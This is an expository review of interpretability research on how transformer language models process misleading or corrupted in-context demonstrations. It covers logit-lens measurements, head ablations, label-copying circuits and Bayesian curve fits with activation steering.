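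## Measurements inside models given misleading demonstrations

A model that answers wrongly after misleading demonstrations may be using only the wrong task, or both the right and wrong tasks may still be active, with the wrong one influencing the answer slightly more. Researchers can seldom tell these cases apart from the answers alone. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also record its intermediate values, or change them and see how this affects the answer.

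### Reading and changing a model's activity

A transformer processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers at each token position, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, while components called MLPs work on one position at a time. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

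The "logit lens" applies this last step early. If $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, the lens computes

$$W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. A linear probe is a looser test, in which researchers train a small classifier to find a piece of information in $h_\ell$. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses.

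Neither method shows what causes an answer. To test that, researchers remove a head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output, then run the model again. Zeros can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the head's role. Activation patching is a related method that copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

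### Where correct and incorrect demonstrations diverge

The best-known study of this kind is *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). It tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, on 14 text-classification datasets. Each prompt had up to 40 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels rotated by one fixed rule. The study scored the models' answers against the true labels.

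GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 demonstrations with rotated labels than after 40 with correct labels. Accuracy measured with the logit lens showed almost no difference between the two conditions in the early layers. The gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with rotated ones. In other models, the two conditions diverged at different depths, such as layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B.

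Stopping the model early therefore improved its accuracy after rotated labels, an effect that Halawi and colleagues call overthinking. The table gives average accuracy after rotated labels, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | Late heads removed | Late MLPs removed | Late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
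| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads account for nearly the whole effect. GPT-NeoX shows no clear effect, so the result is less general than it would appear from GPT-J alone.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The team searched for a variant that attends to the labels of demonstrations in the query's class and makes those labels more probable. They chose five such heads in GPT-J using a toy dataset of plants, animals and sports. Setting these heads to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and rotated demonstrations on the 14 real datasets, and accuracy after correct demonstrations fell little. Removing five random heads closed much less of the gap.

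"Overthinking the Truth" calls attention heads that copy incorrect labels from the demonstrations "false induction heads", but they are "false" only because the model's answers are scored against the original labels. If the answers were scored against the rotated labels, the same heads would count as helping the model learn the task.

The early, correct predictions seem to depend on the ordinary meaning of the labels. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a film-review task, predictions from the early layers were no longer more accurate than chance. It looks as if the model applies a prior in its early layers and adds the evidence from the demonstrations later, although Bayes' rule does not require that order.

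*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found late effects, with false rules about the world. Its 3,500 prompts contain demonstrations that follow a pseudoscientific or otherwise mistaken rule. The wording hints that the rule is, for example, someone's personal theory, and the expected answer follows the real rule. Among answers that matched either rule, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real one 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. Some of the answers that followed the false rule may reflect a different reading of the task, since a person who works through several examples of a theory may want the theory's answer.

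Li and colleagues searched the last 12 layers of Qwen3-4B for MLP neurons that the demonstrations activated and that favoured the false answer. The strongest candidates were in the last three layers. Resetting 50 neurons to the values they have without demonstrations moved the margin between the two answers by 0.069 toward the true one. If that margin is in log odds, the odds changed by only about 7%, so most of the effect must come from outside these neurons.

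### One corrupted demonstration among several correct ones

When all the demonstrations are wrong in the same way, the prompt competes with what the model learned in pretraining. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) instead made the demonstrations disagree with each other. The model had to infer an unknown arithmetic operator in one task and the meanings of invented words in the other. Neither task could be done better than chance without demonstrations. They corrupted one demonstration in each prompt, leaving up to seven correct ones, and tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

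A single corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. In the operator task, when the corruption changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the corrupted operator in 81% of cases. The bad example therefore supplied a rule as well as adding noise. The damage also depended on the example's position, which should not matter if the demonstrations are independent.

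Linear probes detected both the correct and the corrupted rule in the early and middle layers. Under the logit lens, both rules had low probability until the late layers, where their probabilities rose together. In the last layer shown, the correct rule had a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted rule 0.22. Without corruption, the probabilities were 0.53 and 0.00.

These measurements fit several competing signals better than a single inferred task. They are also far from what an ideal predictor would produce if it assumed a shared task. If each demonstration favoured its own rule by 19 to 1, seven correct demonstrations and one corrupted one would favour the correct rule by about 47 million to 1. Even two correct demonstrations and one corrupted one would favour it by 19 to 1, but the probabilities above give less than 2 to 1.

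Jiao, Wang and Hu identified two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions and change their output sharply when the demonstration there is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, reduce their support for the correct rule. Removing eight vulnerability heads improved the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on corrupted prompts by 11% in relative terms, and removing five susceptible heads improved Qwen3-0.6B by 10%. In Qwen3-4B, the improvement never exceeded 2%. Removing random heads made all four models worse, so the selected heads contribute to the errors but account for only part of them.

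### Copying labels and matching inputs

Yang and colleagues separated recognition heads from learning heads, and their results offer one reason why induction heads can both help and mislead. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that belonged to the demonstrated label set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but left most answers within the set. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads, which make the labels in the prompt more probable whether or not they are right for the query. Halawi and colleagues used a narrower criterion, since their heads also had to distinguish between classes.

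Copying cannot be the whole mechanism. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that a model that only copied labels would fail whenever the correct label is missing from the demonstrations, as "Canberra" is from a list of other countries' capitals. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, the same kind of rule as Lin and Lee's $a+b+1$, where the answer is usually a number that isn't in the demonstrations. It identifies heads comparable to false induction heads, as well as two other groups of heads that help process such demonstrations.

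*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced the process in more detail in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Its main prompts used arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In the middle layers, some heads write the class of each demonstration's input into the position of its label. Later, about 90 "reader" heads compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. About two dozen "brake" heads make the most recent label less likely.

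Patching supports this account. Exchanging the labels changed the answer by altering what the readers copy, and changing the class of one input did so by altering what they match. Replacing an input with another of the same class and length had almost no effect.

No single head is essential. In Qwen3-4B, removing 20 readers together lowered the log odds of the correct label by 0.74, and removing the brakes raised them by 1.39, but removing any single head changed them by at most 0.14. The five heads that Halawi and colleagues removed may likewise belong to a larger group. Liu also concluded that the mechanism is distributed, because the label-promoting heads in that study were sufficient but not necessary for the effect.

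When Gao and Gao used labels that describe the classes, the readers and brakes carried the part of the answer that followed the demonstrations. The part that followed the labels' ordinary meaning came from outside this circuit. At least in this setting, demonstrations and word meanings are separate signals that combine in the answer. With flipped labels, the two signals would favor opposite answers.

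Their measurements also suggest why extra demonstrations have less and less effect. Each reader has a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels. One reader in Qwen3-4B gave matching labels 0.18 of its attention when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. The additional demonstrations mostly shared the existing attention, whereas in Bayes' rule each independent demonstration contributes its full likelihood ratio.

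### A wrongly labelled copy of the query

A demonstration can indicate a task and also provide an answer to copy. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, studied both effects by placing the query itself, with a wrong label, among the demonstrations. They tested eight models with 1.6 to 40 billion parameters.

They first tested whether the models recognised each task by applying the logit lens at a demonstration's label and looking for a word that names the task. In a prompt about capitals, "capital" became the top-ranked token at layer 17, but it disappeared from the top ranks when "foo" and "bar" replaced the city names. By this test, the models recognised film-review sentiment, capitals and object colours, but not question types or the emotions in a set of conversations.

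| | Wrongly labelled copy of the query | No similar demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Task recognised | Accuracy falls; small models tend to give the copy's label, large ones the right answer | Models rely on pretraining, and labels matter little |
| Task not recognised | Models give the copy's label, large ones most often | Models tend to give the first demonstration's label |

In the simplest Bayesian theories, a demonstration's similarity to the query has no separate effect, so these theories do not predict the special influence of a demonstration that repeats the query. A broader Bayesian predictor could justify copying that demonstration's answer, since text that repeats a question usually repeats the answer, but it would need to represent information about particular inputs as well as about the task.

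Model size has opposite effects in the two rows. Larger models copy more when they don't recognise the task, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because they detect similarity better. When they do recognise the task, what they learned in pretraining more often overrides the copied label.

The recognition test is limited because it depends on choosing one word to stand for each task, and a model could distinguish question types without ranking the word "question" highly. The two factors are also not fully independent, since a wrong label can weaken recognition while offering an answer to copy. In Llama 2 7B, changing the label of a copied "lime" from "green" to "gold" made the word "color" harder to decode at that label.

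### Predicting with a rule and stating it

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested whether a model that infers and applies a single rule can also state it. The study used 48 artificial rules and four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each input had seven or eight attributes, with values of low, medium or high, and the rule depended on only some of them. For example, a rule might require the second attribute to be high and the fifth to be low. The prompts contained 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to identify the rule uniquely among those allowed.

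When the models answered directly, they got 67% to 83% of new queries right. Predictions from the rules they stated were right only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The stated rule almost never matched the true one on all possible inputs. The models usually listed nearly every attribute as relevant. They did much better when given the true rule, so difficulty in applying a rule does not explain the gap.

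A model might use a rule internally that it cannot state, and Liu, Wan and Liu did not measure internal activity. But the direct answers are also well short of ideal, at 67% to 83% accuracy. A Bayesian predictor that considered only the allowed rules would get every query right, because the examples fit only one of them. The observed accuracy could come from a looser method, such as comparing the query with similar examples.

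Training can close the gap. The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested on rules that require a minimum number of conditions to hold.

| Training | Direct predictions correct | Rules stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and predicting | 98% | 97% |

After being trained only to state rules, the model could state almost every rule, but its predictions were no better than chance. Stating a rule and using it are therefore separate abilities, and a model's failure to state a rule is weak evidence that it has not inferred the rule.

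### What a fitted Bayesian curve can show

Bigelow and colleagues make the strongest quantitative case that models behave like Bayesian predictors. Besides varying the number of demonstrations, they steered the models, which means adding a fixed vector to the activity of one layer. To make the vector, they subtracted the average activity on prompts without a behaviour from the average on prompts with it. With steering, their equation for the log odds of the behaviour becomes

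$$\log\frac{q(c\mid P)}{q(c'\mid P)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the strength of steering and $a$ is its effect per unit. Because this new term does not depend on $N$, the number of demonstrations, they interpret it as a change in the log prior odds, $b$.

As an invented example, suppose that $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 36 demonstrations. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. Small changes in steering can therefore greatly change the number of demonstrations needed. For the unusual personalities, the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

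A preference for one word cannot explain the effect of steering, because the matching answer was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half. But steering usually worked only in one or a few layers, and the equation failed when the steering was too strong. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

The good fit does not show that the models compute a posterior. Any system that adds up support for two answers and converts the total into a probability can produce the same curve. In a Bayesian calculation, the support from each demonstration must equal its log likelihood ratio, but Bigelow and colleagues estimated both $b$ and $\gamma$ from the answers and did not measure the likelihoods separately. They also fitted averages over many prompts, which can rise smoothly even if the answer to each prompt switches suddenly. They leave open how the models carry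 out the inference.

Similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. Wang, Tse and Zhu found that partly wrong labels affected transformers, state-space models and hybrids in similar ways. They also averaged the outputs of selected heads on prompts with demonstrations, and added these averages while the models processed prompts without demonstrations. On tasks that rely on stored knowledge, this improved performance in several models but had little effect on Mamba2, which suggests that Mamba2 uses a different mechanism.

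A curve fitted under one set of conditions may also fail under another. Gao and Gao used prompts with 12 demonstrations to fit a formula for the readers' attention. The formula predicted attention fairly well when each class had only one demonstration, but overestimated it for more than 90% of heads when there were 18 demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues tested their equation on steering strengths left out of the fit, but the demonstrations in every prompt still agreed with each other.

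Prompts with conflicting demonstrations would be a harder test. Bigelow and colleagues start from a likelihood under which 40 demonstrations of a behaviour and 20 against it should have the same effect as 20 in favour, before any discount for prompt length. The order of the demonstrations should not matter. The experiments with one corrupted demonstration suggest that at least the prediction about order would fail for real models.
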